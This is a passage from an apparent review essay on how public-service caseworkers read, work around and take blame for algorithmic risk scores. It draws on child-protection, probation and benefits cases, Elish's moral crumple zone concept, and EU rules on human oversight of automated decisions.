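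The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm. On average, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children with scores available, a small difference compared with how much children vary. The reduction was much larger among the most severely affected 1 percent of the whole sample, which included about 0.6 percent of children with scores available and 1.5 percent of the others.

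The teams appear to have investigated different children. For example, a team might investigate 30 of 100 families whether or not it sees a score. If the score leads it to investigate five families that need help instead of five that are safe, children can benefit even though the number of investigations stays the same.

Other results support this explanation. Children screened out by teams that had a score later suffered less harm, as measured by the index, than those screened out by teams without one. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had scores, compared with 6 percent when teams did not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably did not make them look harder for injuries.

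The meeting notes give some idea of how the score helped. When it was available, notes were more likely to mention siblings or custody and more likely to contain words such as "new" and "prior", each by about 4 percentage points. The score helped most with complicated referrals, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in the notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

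A worker in one of these meetings could truthfully say that the score had not decided the case, even if it had led someone to ask where a sibling was living and the answer had changed the decision. Interviewers who only ask whether workers followed the score would miss this influence.

The evidence for a benefit is promising but not overwhelming. The result for the harm index was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and none of the six was significant at the usual 5 percent level on its own. They also found no clear effect on new referrals or removals from home. However, when the score was temporarily unavailable for children who should have had one, the results resembled those of the control group, as one would expect if access to the score made the difference.

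Access to the score also seemed to remove a large racial gap in investigations of children with below-median scores, whereas in Allegheny staff had reduced a gap in the tool's scores. But this study's sample contained only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. The researchers also withdrew a highly significant result from an earlier draft, which showed a reduction in health disparities, after finding a statistical programming error.

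These results don't mean that workers should have followed the score more closely. Among children who scored 20 but whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and only 0.1 above with it. Requiring an investigation at a score of 20 might therefore have helped many children before teams could see the score, but far fewer once they could use it as they chose.

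The studies may differ partly because teams saw the score at different points in the meeting. Teams in the larger Colorado county saw it before they deliberated, while Douglas County's teams saw it after reaching a preliminary decision. If a score helps mainly by changing what people discuss, it will probably help less once the discussion is nearly over. The western county's study had no hospital records, so it could have missed any benefit of this kind.

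### Advice that officials already agree with

Dutch experiments suggest another reason why a score may seldom change minds. In *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement. Adding an explanation did not increase their trust.

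This resembles the Douglas County meetings, where nobody questioned a score that supported the team's view. Officials who respond this way will resist some bad advice, but also good advice that contradicts a mistaken belief.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested whether people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. In an experiment with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow such advice, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants.

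The second test came shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the same officials might respond differently a few years later. The participants also made hypothetical decisions, with no supervisor counting their overrides and no family at risk of harm.

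## How the cases compare: reading scores, workarounds, blame and authority

The workplaces in this table differ in almost everything that might affect how a caseworker responds to a score, whereas participants in an experiment all get the same task. The last column rates the evidence about what workers say and do, which can be limited even where a tool is well documented.

| Workplace | Who decides | Where the score enters | What the worker can change | Who watches | Evidence about workers |
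|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County hotline | Supervisor, after a screener's recommendation | Before the recommendation | The decision, but few inputs | Analytics team | Strong: interviews, observation and decision records |
| Douglas County teams | Team, with a supervisor's approval | After a preliminary decision | The decision | Supervisors and managers | Strong on meetings, weak on private views |
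| Wisconsin foster care | Staff, but software sets the payment | After staff fill in a form | The answers | Managers, who check deadlines | Good, but only two case managers interviewed |
| US housing county | Software sets the place in the queue | Before the waiting list | Can run another assessment | Not reported | Thin |
| Danish job centres | Caseworker | Mostly not yet in use | What goes into the file | Managers; clients can read files | Good on casework, weak on scores |
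| Scandinavian debt office | Caseworker | As the phone rings | How the call goes | Managers and colleagues | Strong for one office |
| Rotterdam work coaches | Coach | No score, but a dashboard | The records and the order of clients | Managers, quality officers and colleagues | Fair, but few regular coaches |
| Dutch probation | Officer advises, judge decides | Before the officer's final judgement | The judgement and, in principle, the answers | Prosecutors and judges see the score | Weak: five officers, paraphrased |
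| Dutch childcare benefits | Handler | Before the file arrives | The treatment of the file | Managers looking for fraud | Weak: hearings and old files |
| Michigan unemployment | Software, until the law changed | Throughout | Nothing in an automatic finding | Not reported | None from staff |

The best evidence comes from agencies that gave researchers access, and most of those agencies let their staff make the decisions. The worst public failures came from agencies looking for benefit fraud, but published research barely covers their frontline staff. Caseworkers as a group may therefore have less freedom than these studies suggest.

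### What workers take a score to mean

Workers in several offices read the score as an answer to the question they faced, whatever it officially predicted. Douglas County's teams needed a yes or a no, so they dismissed scores in the middle of the scale. Debt collectors about to answer a call took a repayment forecast as a warning about the caller's temper. In the Dutch benefits department, people treated predicted errors as suspected fraud.

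With practice, Allegheny's screeners learned to predict the tool's scores well, because they guessed a score and saw the real one minutes later. They rarely found out what happened to the child, so they had much less chance to learn whether the tool was right. A worker in that position can easily feel confident about a score only because it is familiar.

Immediate feedback doesn't always correct a mistake, since the debt collectors kept misreading the icon even after many calm calls. Their misreading seems to have had little effect on how they treated callers, but a family could lose its childcare benefit if a handler mistook an error for fraud.

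### Why workarounds move with the arrangement

When the software takes its data from existing records, workers mostly argue with the result, because they can't change the inputs without damaging official records. They might blame a high score on a custody dispute or an old allegation. Wisconsin's foster-care workers filled in the needs assessment (CANS) themselves, so they changed the answers when they had no easy way to reject the payment it produced.

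A Dutch benefit handler received files that the model had already selected, with no reasons the handler could dispute. The handler could still decide how to treat the parent, for example by phoning about a missing receipt, but could not help people the model had wrongly passed over. In offices in Rotterdam and Denmark, where there was often no recommendation to reject, workers withheld information instead, by entering the minimum or keeping their private labels out of the files.

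Being able to change the answers doesn't fully explain why workers do it. The Wisconsin staff filled in four tools, but the researchers report changed answers only for CANS, which affected money and placements. Two of the others triggered nothing automatically. The lack of reported changes is harder to explain for the anti-trafficking tool, since staff disliked its compulsory referrals and could presumably have left a warning sign off the form. They may have considered hiding a possible trafficking case much more serious than exaggerating a child's needs, or they may have left signs off but been less willing to admit it.

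The Dutch probation service would be a good place to test the explanation, because its officers could in principle either change an answer or openly depart from the result. If changing an answer was easier than justifying a departure in writing, some officers may have changed answers when a result was close to a cut-off. An unusually large number of results just on one side of 30 or 50 percent would be a reason to look more closely.

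If caseworkers control any of the inputs, they can change an answer instead of overriding the tool, and the change isn't recorded as an override. An agency that makes overriding unpleasant may therefore get fewer overrides and worse data.

### Testing the moral crumple zone

The concept of a moral crumple zone came from research on accidents, not public services. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator nearest to a failure with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

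One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and they responded wrongly to a stall they could have recovered from. American headlines focused on the pilots. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

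Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that this left the pilot as the only part of the system that could officially malfunction. Agencies can create the same effect when they describe a risk score as only advice and say that a professional always makes the final choice, because any bad decision is then the professional's by definition.

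Applied to casework, the concept makes three claims: the official formally decides, has little practical control, and takes the blame for failure.

Officials formally made the decision, or at least a substantial part of it, in most of these workplaces. Michigan's automatic fraud findings were the clearest exception. Dutch probation officers only gave advice, and Wisconsin's software calculated the foster payment from the answers staff entered.

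The evidence that officials had little practical control is much more mixed. The strongest support comes from Dutch benefit handlers, who received files without reasons and felt they had little discretion. Douglas County's teams had more control, because their decision stood unless they chose to change it. Probation officers could reject a score when giving advice, but they could not have known that the software had used the wrong formula, so they had almost no control over whether the information behind their advice was correct.

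One objection to the concept is that officials keep more control than it assumes. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials and found that they most often combined an algorithmic tool with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. This finding relies on officials' own descriptions of their work. The Allegheny records support the objection more strongly, because they show that staff often made the decision that fitted the family's history even when the displayed score was wrong.

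But the concept still applies. The Air France pilots also had enough information to save the plane. Elish argues that the automated system had made it hard for them to use that information, partly because they had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers. A screener who is allowed to override a score but expects trouble for doing so is in a similar but milder position.

The claim that frontline workers take the blame has the least support. Official criticism over OxRec was directed at the probation service's management, the childcare-benefits scandal brought down the cabinet, and Michigan's agency had to answer to auditors, courts and the legislature. None of these official responses singled out a frontline worker.

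Elish accepts that some failures do not produce a crumple zone. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The software had failed to perform as designed, and the technician could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned. When the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline.

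OxRec resembles the Therac-25 in three ways. The officers could not see the fault, the software did not work as its developers intended, and the public learned about the fault from an official report that had already identified its causes. So even on Elish's account, the officers were unlikely to become a "crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's failure.

Elish expects a moral crumple zone to form soon after a dramatic and highly publicised event. In child protection, this could be the death of a child whose case a worker had closed despite a score of 20. None of the studies of these workplaces follows such a case, so they don't test the concept where it is most likely to apply.

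### Whom workers fear

Workers talk more about blame from people inside their agency than from the public. In Allegheny, a supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that "someone's watching" to make sure staff assign most of the high-risk cases for investigation. Managers there noticed when workers disagreed with the tool, so workers could protect themselves by agreeing with its score. In Rotterdam, coaches worried about a weekly list of missing data. Managers noticed incomplete records, so coaches could protect themselves by filling in a box.

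Colleagues and managers can push a worker in different directions. Allegheny's investigators complained about being sent to families for no apparent reason, which gave supervisors grounds to close a case that the tool had flagged. Some workers wanted the tool to help them justify decisions to the people affected, not just give them a number. In Rotterdam, by contrast, some colleagues added to the pressure from managers by checking each other's records.

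Few of these fears involve courts. Courts would matter most to Dutch probation officers, whose reports go to judges, but the published summary of the officers' interviews doesn't mention any fear of criticism in court.

Caseworkers mention newspapers almost as rarely, which is surprising in child protection. They may take the risk of scandal so much for granted that they don't bring it up when a researcher asks about a score. Some American screening staff are reluctant to close a possibly dangerous case, but this could come from concern for the child as easily as from fear of headlines.

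The studies document a good deal of fear among caseworkers, but no instance of an agency disciplining or dismissing one for following or departing from a score. The closest thing to a formal penalty was in Wisconsin, where submitting CANS forms late could count against workers in their performance reviews.

The fear could still be reasonable. If workers comply because they expect trouble, managers have nobody to punish, so the records would look the same whether the threat was real or imagined. Allegheny's managers could have reduced this uncertainty by telling staff whether there was a limit on overrides and what would happen to anyone who exceeded it.

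### Whether a matching score protects the worker

If disagreeing with a score is risky, agreeing should be safer. A caseworker in the Douglas County transcripts analysed by Eiermann and colleagues said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." In that case the tool would protect the worker from blame more than it would leave the worker to take the blame for its errors.

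Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), describe a similar argument about judges. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score. They cite Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation if their decision turned out to be wrong.

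Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public would in fact blame a judge less. About 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

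Participants blamed a judge who had followed an algorithm's advice slightly more than one who had decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale, or about 0.8 points. Rejecting the advice increased the blame by about 6 percent of the scale. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. These effects were small, and a later experiment with a new sample found no significant difference. There was some evidence that people blamed the judge more if they thought the judge had handed over a decision that judges should make themselves.

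*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. The results indicate that people did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did.

But neither experiment tests the protection that a hotline screener is likely to want. Judges are prominent and have high status, whereas a screener's work may go through several layers of review. The participants were also members of the public, while screeners talk more about their managers. If a manager counts overrides, a worker who agrees with the score doesn't add to the count. Agreeing could therefore protect a worker in a monthly meeting but might not help after a newspaper report.

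### Authority on paper and in practice

Dutch benefit handlers had the formal authority to decide but seem to have had little practical power to overrule the model. Wisconsin's foster-care workers, by contrast, had no formal authority to set a foster parent's payment, but could often get the amount they wanted by changing the answers entered into the tool. A Danish caseworker could quietly relax a legal requirement in much the same way.

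Giest and Klievink cite a finding by Jorna and Wagenaar that computerisation obscures officials' discretion but does not destroy it. The Wisconsin and Danish cases fit this well, and they are also a reason not to assume that more practical authority is always better for clients. When an Allegheny supervisor overrides a mandatory screen-in, there is a written explanation that somebody can check, but a family can't dispute an exaggerated answer they are never told about.

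Workers may also give up some authority before anyone challenges them. Giest and Klievink draw on work by Keiser suggesting that officials consider what they expect their superiors or the computer system to confirm. A screener who chooses a safe recommendation for this reason never has to enter an override, so the agency will see the choice as an independent judgement that agrees with the score.

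### Whether national law explains the differences

Giest and Klievink chose Michigan and the Netherlands partly because their political systems differ. They describe the United States as comparatively majoritarian, which they associate with reform from the top, and the Netherlands as a consensus-based system where change tends to be more gradual. They suggest this may help explain why automation changed officials' jobs more openly in Michigan.

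They present this only as a possibility, and comparing two cases can't separate the effect of the political system from the effects of other differences. Practices also vary a lot within each country. Colorado and Michigan are in the same country, but Colorado's counties left screening to teams of people. Amsterdam planned to show its staff the data behind each fraud label, which the Dutch benefits department had not done.

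Laws explain some features of the work. Colorado requires teams to review referrals, Danish clients' right to read their files helps to explain why caseworkers did not write some labels down, and data-protection law stopped Gladsaxe from combining the records it wanted for its child-protection model. But these laws explain little about why one worker argues with a score and another changes an answer. That seems to depend more on who enters the data, when the worker sees the result and what managers count.

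EU law sets requirements for human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. European regulators' guidance says that routine approval by a person is not enough to avoid this rule, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 Schufa case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation acting on it relies on it heavily. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can understand its limits, interpret its output, watch for over-reliance, and disregard or stop it. Agencies must choose overseers with the necessary training, authority and support. High-risk uses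 include some decisions about public benefits and some assessments of reoffending. After the 2026 amendment, the duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A Dutch benefit handler who received a file without a score or reasons could not have overseen the model in this way. Probation officers would probably also have needed a much better explanation of OxRec. The rules are less likely to help a worker who understands the tool and is allowed to override it, but expects a manager to object. They could even make that worker easier to blame, because an agency that trained someone to stop the tool can ask why they didn't.
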